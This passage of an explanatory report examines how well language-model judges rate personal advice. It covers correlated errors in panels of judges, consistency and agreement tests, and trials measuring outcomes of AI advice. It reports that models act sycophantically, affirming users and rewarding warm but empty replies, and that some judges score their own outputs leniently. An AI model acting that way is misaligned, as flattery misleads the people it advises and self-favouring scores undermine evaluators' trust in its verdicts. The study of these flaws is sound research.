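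The researchers therefore kept each judge's verdicts on the separate qualities and learned new weights from reference labels, most of which recorded human or AI preferences. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. For the loan question, a developer could give more weight to humility and fit with the woman's circumstances, and little or none to length and confidence. But learning those weights requires examples that people have labelled for wisdom, and if the labellers prefer long, confident plans, the weights will favour length and confidence. New weights also can't fix every problem, because the judges agreed less about factual accuracy (64.2%) than about most other qualities.

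A developer also shouldn't reward a reply just for asking questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people were more likely to accept an assistant's answer unchanged when the assistant had asked clarifying questions first, even when the answer contained errors. Reply B's question about the first two loans is wise only if the advice that follows makes good use of the woman's answer, and a judge that sees a single reply can't check that.

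## Does a panel of different models correct a single judge's errors?

Judges differ in their biases, so a developer might combine the verdicts of several. A panel removes errors that vary from judge to judge, but it keeps errors that the judges share. Current models share so many errors that nine of them can provide only about as much information as two independent judges, and panels often do no better than their best member. None of the studies below measured wisdom, and the two closest to personal advice measured emotional intelligence and psychological safety.

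### Why errors should cancel

Suppose five judges compare two pieces of advice. Each picks the wiser one 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority of the five would be right 84% of the time, and a majority of nine such judges 90% of the time. This is an example of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Larger groups are more reliable if voters are right more often than not and vote independently.

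In the earlier invented example, a judge had a 43% chance of choosing reply B, the wiser one, because reply A was longer and had numbered steps. If five judges shared that bias and were otherwise independent, a majority would choose reply B only 37% of the time, so adding judges would make the wrong verdict more likely.

The cost of losing independence can be calculated. Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of an error measures how widely it scatters, and for a panel of n equally accurate judges:

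variance of the panel's average error = (variance of one judge's error / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of judges. If r is higher, the panel does only as well as a smaller number of independent judges would:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. A hundred would be equivalent to 1.66, and no panel with that correlation can exceed 1/r, or 1.67.

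The formula covers only the scatter in judges' errors. If every judge scores advice one point too high, the panel's average is also one point too high, whatever the value of r.

### How alike models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

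Three studies measured the correlation directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers to general prompts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models' forecasts on 568 questions.

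| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The forecasting figure probably overstates the problem for judges of advice, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among them.

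Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On two further sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. But a developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best. Without them, the developer would still have gained 4.5 points by using the panel rather than an average member, which was right 67.5% of the time.

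Counting every vote as separate evidence also makes results look too certain. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, ten judges each compared the same 100 pairs of answers. The difference between the two sides was statistically significant when the 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but not when the sample was treated as 100 pairs.

Choosing judges from different families is only a partial remedy. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors in Kohli's study all came from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a lower correlation may not help much. If two judges wrongly accept bad answers at rates p and q, then:

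share that both accept = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If two judges each pass 10% of harmful replies and their errors are independent, both will pass 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will pass 4.2%, and at 0.26, 3.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them when they used a simple classifier to read models' verdicts on factual claims from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced shared false acceptances from 9.8% to 8.9% with that classifier, but increased them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

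Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open models. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right on 91.5% of general prompts, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On safety comparisons, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those three.

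All these estimates except the forecasting one treat human labels as correct. If people mislabel a pair, every judge that chose correctly appears to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of their labels at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. People who rate advice disagree much more than that, so a measured correlation for advice would be harder to interpret.

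### Twenty models and 100 emotional dilemmas

The early case for panels in something like advice comes from *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 20 models from eight organisations wrote the questions, answered them and judged the answers. The questions were based on short situations written by people, such as one in which Sarah learns that her younger brother is being bullied, but he begs her not to tell their parents. Each model expanded five situations into first-person dilemmas, and all 20 then answered all 100 dilemmas in up to 250 words each.

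Every model judged each reply against one from a fixed reference model, Qwen 1.5 32B, with the pair shown in both orders. The prompt suggested considering authenticity, clarity, empathy, actionability and verbosity, but didn't mention wisdom.

In a parallel study, 102 people recruited online chose between replies from nine of the models. The council's ranking of those nine had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking. But a single judge, DBRX, reached 0.917, and a council of small models reached 0.88. With only nine models, swapping two pairs of adjacent models in the ranking could account for the gap between 0.92 and 0.88.

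When the full council gave one majority verdict per comparison, it found clear differences (confidence intervals that did not overlap) in 73.7% of pairs of models. Mistral Large alone achieved the same figure, and DBRX achieved 50.5%. The council's figure was 90.5% when all 20 judges' votes were counted separately, but Hossain and colleagues warn against counting votes this way.

The council reduced some errors. When the two replies were swapped, the average judge kept its preference in only 49.2% of cases, while the majority verdict stayed the same in 75.3%. Some judges favoured the first reply and others the second, so their position biases partly cancelled. Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the council did. But each had only a twentieth of the votes, and removing self-judgments barely changed the ranking.

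Longer replies still had an advantage when the council judged them. Differences in average length accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores, both for the council and for the average judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose replies averaged 115 words, came last, while its predecessor averaged 228 and came fourth. Among models that averaged more than 200 words, length made little difference.

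Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 of the judges' explanations into 38 possible reasons for preferring a reply. The most common reason was that the winning reply was more actionable, followed by more comprehensive and more detailed. The least common were that it was gentler or softer. People also valued practical replies. They called the better reply emotionally intelligent in 60.9% of cases, actionable in 55.1% and clear in 52.9%, but concise in only 15.9%.

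The 38 reasons don't include admitting what the adviser didn't know or asking for a missing fact. The council would probably have ranked reply A's five-step loan plan above reply B's questions, and the human raters might have too. The high correlation between their rankings may therefore partly reflect a shared preference for detailed plans.

### Three models and 3,000 messages

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 messages in scripted conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Each model then scored all 3,000 messages from 0 to 5 on six criteria, with the same instructions. The table shows how well the three judges agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and allows more than two raters, and by the average ICC between pairs of judges.

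| Criterion | Alpha | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of tone | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Crisis handling | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Safety of advice | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Boundaries, such as not encouraging dependence | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Emotional complexity | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Empathy | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The judges agreed least on empathy as measured by alpha, but by ICC their agreement was about as low on tone and emotional complexity. Tone had a high alpha (0.81) but a low ICC, which Keeman and Keeman attribute to all three judges giving nearly everything a 4 or 5. Such a narrow range of scores would normally lower alpha too, so the 0.81 is hard to interpret.

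The instructions capped the empathy score at 3 for a reply that only sounds warm, yet the judges gave 4 or 5 to some warm but empty replies that a psychologist scored 1 or 2. Keeman and Keeman suspect that training on human approval led all three models to rate the same kind of warmth highly. If so, the panel's errors on empathy overlap with sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a person more than the facts warrant.

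The judges also differed greatly in how many failures they found. These are the shares of relevant messages that each judge scored below the threshold for failure:

| Criterion | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Boundaries | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Safety of advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

Gemini scored its own replies 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, while GPT and Claude each scored their own 0.12 points lower. Keeman and Keeman treat Gemini's figure as self-preference and the other two as mild self-criticism, but each figure combines self-preference with the judge's general leniency.

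Gemini's average score for all 3,000 messages was 4.56, 0.70 above the average of the other two judges. Since Gemini wrote a third of the messages, its gap on the remaining two thirds must have averaged about 0.55. It was therefore about 0.43 points more lenient with its own replies than with the other models'. Claude, the strictest judge, scored its own replies 0.12 below the other judges and the other models' replies about 0.89 below, a difference of 0.77 points in favor of its own. Claude may have been right to mark the other models' replies down, so this doesn't prove bias. GPT's gap was almost the same for its own replies as for the others.

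A psychologist also scored a sample of the messages. On crisis handling, Gemini's scores were on average 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's. Averaging three judges' scores reduces the effect of that leniency to 1.89 / 3 = 0.63 points. If a reply deserves 2.0 and the other two judges score it correctly, the panel gives it 2.63, which is above the failure threshold of 2.5. In the study, GPT and Claude were slightly too strict, by 0.11 and 0.40 points, which would reduce the panel's error to 0.46. Keeman and Keeman report 0.26, possibly because the judges did not all score the same messages.

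The 1.89 is based on one psychologist's scores for only about 11 messages. The psychologist works for the company behind the study, helped design the scoring system and admits to being lenient about advice. The company offers its own judge as the solution. It trained that judge on a weighted mixture of the three models' scores, using the psychologist's ratings to guide the weights. Keeman and Keeman acknowledge that their judge's advantage over any single model therefore holds "by construction". The three models' scores differ regardless of the psychologist's ratings, but the claim that Gemini is too lenient depends on those ratings.

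### Which errors each method can remove

| Method | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging scores | Independent random errors | Shared errors, and part of any one judge's leniency |
| Majority vote | Mistakes made by a minority of judges | Mistakes made by most of them |
| Median score | One judge's extreme score | Leniency or strictness shared by most judges |
| Excluding same-family judges | Self-preference and same-family bias | Tastes shared across families |
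| Choosing a judge for each criterion | A judge's known weakness on that criterion | Errors that all the available judges make |

In the crisis example, the scores are 2.0, 2.0 and 3.89, so the median (the middle score) is 2.0 and the reply correctly fails. But the median helps little when judges agree. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged three judges' scores because the median had no clear advantage. The judges agreed closely, but the panel was consistently stricter than the human experts. Averaging could not correct that, so the researchers calibrated the panel against 300 expert scores.

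Majority voting works well when the criteria are specific and most judges apply them correctly. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, the majority vote of three judges agreed with individual clinicians at a kappa of 0.73, while the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.64. The researchers chose the judges for their agreement with these clinicians, but the result barely changed on tasks not used in the selection. In Reese and colleagues' psychosis study, by contrast, the panel did no better than its best judge.

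A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the judges make. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether chatbots gave in to pressure from simulated emergency patients. The majority of three judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on whether the chatbot gave in. But one physician classed 5 of the 95 conversations as avoiding the issue and the other classed 10, while the panel put none in that category. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

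If the judges are too lenient, a developer can require more than a majority to approve. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models judged whether medical replies were appropriate. When two approvals were enough, the panel passed 16 replies that the stricter of two clinicians rejected. Requiring all four to approve roughly halved that number, though Grok, a strict judge, did about as well alone. Requiring unanimity will also reject more good replies, so it suits a safety check better than a choice between two reasonable pieces of advice.

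Excluding related judges can create a new bias if different replies then get different judges. Suppose Keeman and Keeman had barred each model from judging its own replies. Gemini's replies would have been judged by GPT and Claude, whose scores averaged 4.05 and 3.67 overall. Claude's would have been judged by GPT and the more lenient Gemini, and would have scored about 0.45 points higher even if the replies were equally good. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel can change which model wins. A developer can avoid this bias by using the same unrelated judges for every reply, or by correcting for each judge's leniency first.

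Choosing judges separately for each criterion makes the most of their differences. For empathy, Keeman and Keeman gave Claude 60% of the weight, GPT 25% and Gemini 15%. This reduced the panel's average error relative to the psychologist's ratings from +0.21 to +0.01, although those ratings had also guided the choice of weights. The right choice of judge may also depend on language. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that agreement between judges varied with criterion and language, and was especially weak on cultural sensitivity.

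Taking an average, median or weighted mixture of the judges' scores cannot produce a score outside the range they gave. In one conversation, a user was in immediate danger of self-harm, and the chatbot responded warmly but did not direct the user to urgent help. The psychologist gave this reply 0 for empathy, but the three judges' lowest score was 4, so any of these methods would give at least 4.

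For the loan question, a developer might use one judge to rate humility and another to rate perspective-taking. That choice would be only as good as the human ratings used to make it, as with the weights that Cao and colleagues learned.

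## Can a judge be checked where human ratings are not trusted either?

A developer who doubts the human ratings can still check whether a judge's verdicts are consistent, whether other judges agree with them, and what happens to people who take the advice it prefers. Consistency tests find some errors with little effort but can't show that a judge is right. Agreement between judges indicates accuracy only when they make their mistakes independently. Outcomes come closest to outside evidence, but they are noisy and take a long time to measure, and someone has to decide which outcomes are good. None of the studies below measured wisdom. They cover general questions, emotional support, everyday advice, business advice and a decision about giving to charity.

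The doubt about human ratings is reasonable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers made correlation with human judgement the main test of model judges without working out what the human judgements measure. A judge's ratings may match human ratings closely because it has learned the raters' preference for long, confident plans.

### Stable preferences

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced Sage, which tests judges without human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. Each of 13 models compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they were closer in quality.

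Sage calculates the share of pairs on which a judge's verdicts in the two orders conflict. It also calculates the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. This second figure also reflects cycles, in which a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because no ranking fits all three preferences.

| Judge | Conflicting pairs, easy | Conflicting pairs, hard | Verdicts to change per question, hard |
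|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.5 |

The students' figures aren't directly comparable with the models'. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so their conflicts include ordinary disagreement between people. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and some judges from 2026 are much less sensitive to order.

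Cycles are a small part of the problem. When the verdicts on a pair conflict, at least one has to change. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs per hard question. These conflicts account for nearly all of its 4.1 changes. The count may understate cycles slightly, because the counting method can keep whichever of two conflicting verdicts fits the ranking better.

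The researchers put a full run of the test at under $7 and less than an hour, and estimated that having people make the same comparisons would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. The test also gives a minimum error rate. If the six answers have a true ranking, the judge has made at least as many mistakes as the number of verdicts that must change to fit a ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, that is about 14% of its verdicts.

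### Consistent and wrong

There is no matching maximum on a judge's errors, because a judge that is always wrong can still get a perfect score on Sage. If one judge ranks every set of answers perfectly and a second always gives the opposite verdict, the second judge's verdicts fit the reverse ranking just as consistently, so both get perfect scores. A judge that always picks the longer reply does too, because comparisons by length can't form a cycle and don't depend on the order in which the replies are shown.

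The Sage researchers found that less consistent models made more errors on two sets of labelled comparisons, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign. But the 13 models ranged from small and weak to among the strongest of their time, and weak models tend to do badly on every test. The labelled comparisons also largely covered things like facts, mathematics and following instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence that the more consistent of two strong judges is better at judging advice.

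Making a judge more consistent can entrench a bad standard. The researchers suspected that judges were changing their criteria from pair to pair, so they had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of replies. Conflicts fell by 16.1%. For the woman deciding whether to lend her brother money a third time, a judge might write a rubric that rewards a concrete plan. The judge would then prefer reply A, the five-step plan, more consistently than before, and would never give reply B much credit for asking about the first two loans.

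A cycle isn't always a mistake either. Suppose a judge compares three replies on three criteria and ranks them as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | X | Y | Z |
| Perspective-taking | Y | Z | X |
| Practical help | Z | X | Y |

If the judge picks whichever reply wins on more criteria, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The ranking on each criterion is consistent, and the cycle comes from counting the criteria equally. A developer could remove it by giving the criteria different weights, but can't tell from consistency alone which one should count most. The minimum error rate is also meaningless here, because it assumes a single true ranking.

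### What three judges reveal about one another

Unlike consistency, agreement between judges can show how accurate each judge is under strong assumptions, even if nobody knows any of the correct answers.

Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question about each reply, such as whether it overlooks a fact it needs, and the true answer is yes for half of the replies. Let T be the true answer and J₁, J₂ and J₃ the judges' verdicts, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Each judge is right with some probability p, which is the same whether the true answer is yes or no.

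When a judge is right, its verdict times the truth is +1, and when it is wrong, the product is −1. The average product measures how far the judge is above chance:

a = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A judge that guesses has a = 0, and a perfect judge has a = 1. Nobody can calculate a directly, because T is unknown. But a developer can multiply two judges' verdicts together. T × T is always 1, so inserting it changes nothing:

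J₁ × J₂ = (J₁ × T) × (J₂ × T)

If the two judges' errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages, a₁ × a₂. Because yes and no are equally common, this average is also the correlation between the two judges' verdicts. Three judges give three correlations:

r₁₂ = a₁a₂, r₁₃ = a₁a₃, r₂₃ = a₂a₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the first judge:

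a₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

Suppose the correlations are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Then a₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8 and the first judge is right (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90% of the time. For the second judge, a₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, so it is right 80% of the time. For the third, a₃ = 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5, so it is right 75% of the time.

The developer also has to assume that the judges do better than chance, because judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25% would produce exactly the same correlations as judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75%. That assumption is probably safe when the judges are looking for a missing fact, but less safe when they are rating a subtle quality that models may have learned to dislike.

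### How a shared taste inflates the result

Now suppose the three judges also share a taste. All of them tend to pass replies that sound warm, whether or not anything is missing. Their accuracies are still 90%, 80% and 75%, but they now make more of their mistakes on the same replies, and this adds 0.2 to each correlation. The developer sees 0.68, 0.60 and 0.50, and calculates:

a₁² = 0.68 × 0.60 / 0.50 = 0.816, so a₁ = 0.903

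| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with the shared taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| Third | 75% | 75% | 83% |

Every judge appears better although none has improved, and the weakest judge appears to gain the most. An extra 0.2 isn't extreme. In this example it corresponds to correlations of 0.29 to 0.42 between the judges' errors, and the panels in the previous section had average correlations from 0.21 to 0.77.

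The three correlations can't reveal a shared taste, because three unknown accuracies can fit them exactly. A fourth judge helps a little, because there are then six correlations and only four accuracies, so a shared taste may produce correlations that no four accuracies fit exactly. But if all four judges are equally accurate and share the taste equally, the six correlations rise together and still fit. In the extreme case, judges that rate advice only by its length agree every time, and the formula gives each of them an accuracy of 100%.

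Disagreement is more informative. If two judges give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong.

### Three certificates for emotional support

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to validate model judges without using human ratings as the reference. They tested 49 models from eight families on short conversations about matters such as grief, loneliness and relationships, with GPT-5.5 playing the person in need. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on nine qualities. Four other models also scored a sample of 297 conversations.

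One of the nine qualities, advice restraint, is closely related to wise advice. It measures whether a model refrains from giving advice when the user wants to be heard. Its average score among the leading models was 8.28 out of 10, the lowest of the nine, compared with 9.60 for safety. The paper calls it the lowest quality for every leading model, but its own scores contradict this. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 9.17 for restraint and 7.95 for matching the user's emotional tone. An average of 8.28 also doesn't mean that models rarely hold back advice.

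More strikingly, restraint fell by 2.44 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17). No other step between successive models lowered it by more than 0.5. The average of all nine qualities fell by only 0.32, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop. When the researchers told GPT-5 to reflect and validate, and to give advice only if asked, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points. The later GPT-5.4 regained 1.71 points without that instruction.

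Is the drop real? Huang and colleagues offer three "certificates" that the judging can be trusted:

1. Judges from different families agree on how the models rank.
2. The findings recur when judges from other families do the scoring.
3. Older judges, released up to 17 months before the main one, also agree with it, and the more capable ones agree more.

The first two certificates are both forms of agreement, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they rest on the same five judges. If the five shared a taste, it would strengthen both certificates, just as it raised all three estimates in the example above. The third adds judges of a different age, which would expose a quirk found only in recent models. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so agreement that grows with capability could reflect shared error as well as shared insight.

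Scores from other judges also cast doubt on the size of the drop. In the test with the added instruction, Claude gave GPT-5's ordinary replies 5.91 for restraint, while GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, a Chinese model, gave the same replies between 8.1 and 8.5. The instruction raised their scores too, but by about 1.6 points instead of 3.46. Claude had scored GPT-4.1 at 8.27, so if the other two judges gave GPT-4.1 about the same score as Claude did, most of the drop would disappear.

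A check that uses no judge gives better evidence that something changed. The researchers counted phrases that signal unsolicited advice, such as "have you tried". GPT-5 used them in 35% of its turns and GPT-4.1 in 18%. The count doesn't show whether the advice was welcome, and across 50 models it correlated only weakly with the judge's scores (−0.34). But it is unlikely to be biased toward the same kinds of replies as the judges are.

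The researchers also compared the judges' scores with participants' own ratings from real conversations in which one person supported another. The rank correlation was about 0.40. Many of the human ratings were tied, and Kendall's tau, which handles ties better, was only 0.15. On the same kind of conversation, Claude's scores correlated with those of three other judges at 0.75 to 0.85. The judges therefore agreed with one another far more than with the participants. Noise in the human ratings could explain much of that gap, and so could a taste that the judges share. Huang and colleagues concede that their findings hold up among model judges but that no outside human standard has certified them.

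Their work also shows that agreement tests can find faults in a judge's instructions without human ratings. When scoring how badly a model contradicts its own character, Claude gave 222 conversations a score of 8 or more, and GPT-5.4 gave 218 of them less than 3. The instructions probably didn't make clear whether a 10 meant many contradictions or none.

Another of their checks depends less on agreement. They set up artificial models with known traits and predicted how the rubric should rank them, and 13 of 16 predictions were correct. A developer could test a judge of wise advice in the same way, by deleting the question about the first two loans from reply B and seeing whether the reply's score falls. This tests the judge on one planted fault at a time, and someone still has to decide that the missing question is a fault.

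### Better ratings, same behaviour

The most direct test of a judge would be whether the advice it prefers helps people more. A common shortcut is to ask raters to predict the benefit. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) collected 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. They had 161 people compare replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two well-liked Reddit users without knowing who had written them. The raters, whom the paper loosely calls experts, were teachers, coaches, counsellors, personnel managers and others whose jobs involve giving advice.

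The raters preferred both models' replies to those of the Reddit users. They scored GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on effectiveness, clarity, support, fit to the person and willingness to ask again. GPT-5 did better only in that its replies seemed less sycophantic. When the raters ranked the replies, the two models placed about equal overall. GPT-4o was ahead on likely long-term benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

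This ranking doesn't support Huang and colleagues' result, though it may look like more evidence that GPT-5 was a step backwards. In their instruction test, Claude gave GPT-4o only 4.13 for restraint, even lower than GPT-5's score. The Reddit users had asked for advice, so a model that readily gives it has an advantage with them but would do worse with someone who wants to be heard. A judge therefore has to distinguish between these two kinds of conversation.

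Kumar and colleagues also found that raters' preferences depended on the question they were asked. In a second study, where a model had edited all the replies, raters ranked edited human advice first overall but edited GPT-4o advice first for long-term benefit. Neither ranking measures what would have happened to anyone who followed the advice.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured a real decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

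Participants rated the AI advisers far higher than the human ones, by 0.98 standard deviations for how rational the adviser seemed and 0.92 for trustworthiness. They also found the AI more sycophantic, and the transcripts support this, with 87% of AI advisers affirming what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% of human advisers.

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
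|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another person | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| Nobody | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that advice had no effect, since the figures are compatible with AI advice having lowered donations by about £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice. But a large gap in ratings clearly didn't bring a comparably large gap in behaviour. A judge trained to predict those ratings would have strongly preferred the AI's advice, but its preference would have been almost useless for predicting what people did.

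In Maier and colleagues' study, when advisers proposed an amount, the AI's average was £36.7 and the human advisers' was £35.9. When the researchers asked the model directly what it would give, it chose the full £97 in all 20 attempts. They suggest that the model moved towards the views of the person it was advising during the conversation. A judge that reads only a model's first reply would miss this shift.

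### Following people after the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that recruited 2,302 British adults for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group.

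The people who had discussed a problem had no better well-being than the control group. They felt slightly worse just after the conversation, and by the follow-up the difference on a combined well-being score was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

Without a control group, Luettgau and colleagues would have reached a more favorable conclusion about GPT-4o's advice. People who followed its advice about their problem improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. But in the control group, people who acted on suggestions about their hobbies improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't. People who are ready to change something may both take more advice and feel better anyway. The researchers also had to rely on participants' own reports of what they had done.

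Other trials have had mixed results:

- *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a month of talking to an AI designed to seek a relationship had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. Conversations about emotional topics went with somewhat worse emotional health, but only after repeated use, so a test of one session would have missed it.
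- Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. Feelings of closeness to the AI changed mainly with repeated use, and much less with whether the model knew about the person. The trial measured attitudes and what people disclosed, not how their relationships turned out.
- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) followed American students for six weeks and found improvements in mood and loneliness among those given a well-being app with a chatbot. The app also offered exercises and rewards, so the chatbot's advice may not deserve the credit.

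Financial outcomes are easier to measure than well-being. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan business owners, some of whom received a GPT-4 assistant. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, and those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

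The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to carry out different parts of it. The advice seems to have harmed one group and perhaps helped the other, yet a judge reading the transcripts would have had little reason to score the two groups' advice differently. The advice may be at fault for the harm, since a wise adviser considers what a particular person is likely to do with it. An outcome also reflects both the person's choices and the adviser's advice.

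### Why outcomes are slow and noisy

Many things besides one conversation affect a person's life, so a trial needs many people to detect the effect of advice. Let d be the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. For a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level:

people needed in each group ≈ 21 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 230 people in each group. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 because they were testing several outcomes and needed a stricter threshold. Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires about 8,400, although measuring people both before and after the advice reduces the number. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, had 26 to 28 people in each group. By this formula, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more,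 a very large effect for a chatbot.

None of these trials tested a judge. To test one, a developer would have to randomly give people either the advice the judge rates higher or the advice it rates lower. Suppose 30% of people who get replies like A later regret their decision about a loan, compared with 25% of those who get replies like B. Detecting that difference would take about 1,700 people per group, all facing a similar decision, and perhaps a year to see whether the brothers repay. The two replies would also have to differ in ways that affect what people do, and many people would ignore both.

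By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model. The version of GPT-4o that Luettgau and colleagues tested was 18 months old when they reported their results.

### Deciding which outcomes are good

Suppose the trial goes ahead anyway, and after a year the women who got reply A have lost less money, while those who got reply B are on better terms with their brothers. The trial has measured both outcomes accurately, but we still can't tell from them which advice was wiser. That depends on how much money a good relationship is worth, which is the question the women started with. The donation experiment has the same difficulty. If the AI had persuaded people to give £20 more, some readers would call its advice generous and others pushy.

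Asking people how they feel after a conversation isn't enough to show whether the advice was wise. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people felt slightly worse at first after discussing a problem than after chatting about hobbies. Wise advice may often have this effect, for example by making someone face the fact that a brother won't repay a loan. A judge checked only against people's mood would learn to mark such advice down. Regret a year later is probably a better measure, but people can come to terms with bad decisions and regret sensible ones that turned out badly.

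Outcomes still add evidence that ratings and agreement don't, because whether a brother repays a loan doesn't depend on which replies anyone prefers. A developer can limit its discretion over which outcomes count by naming them before the trial starts, and can report each one separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

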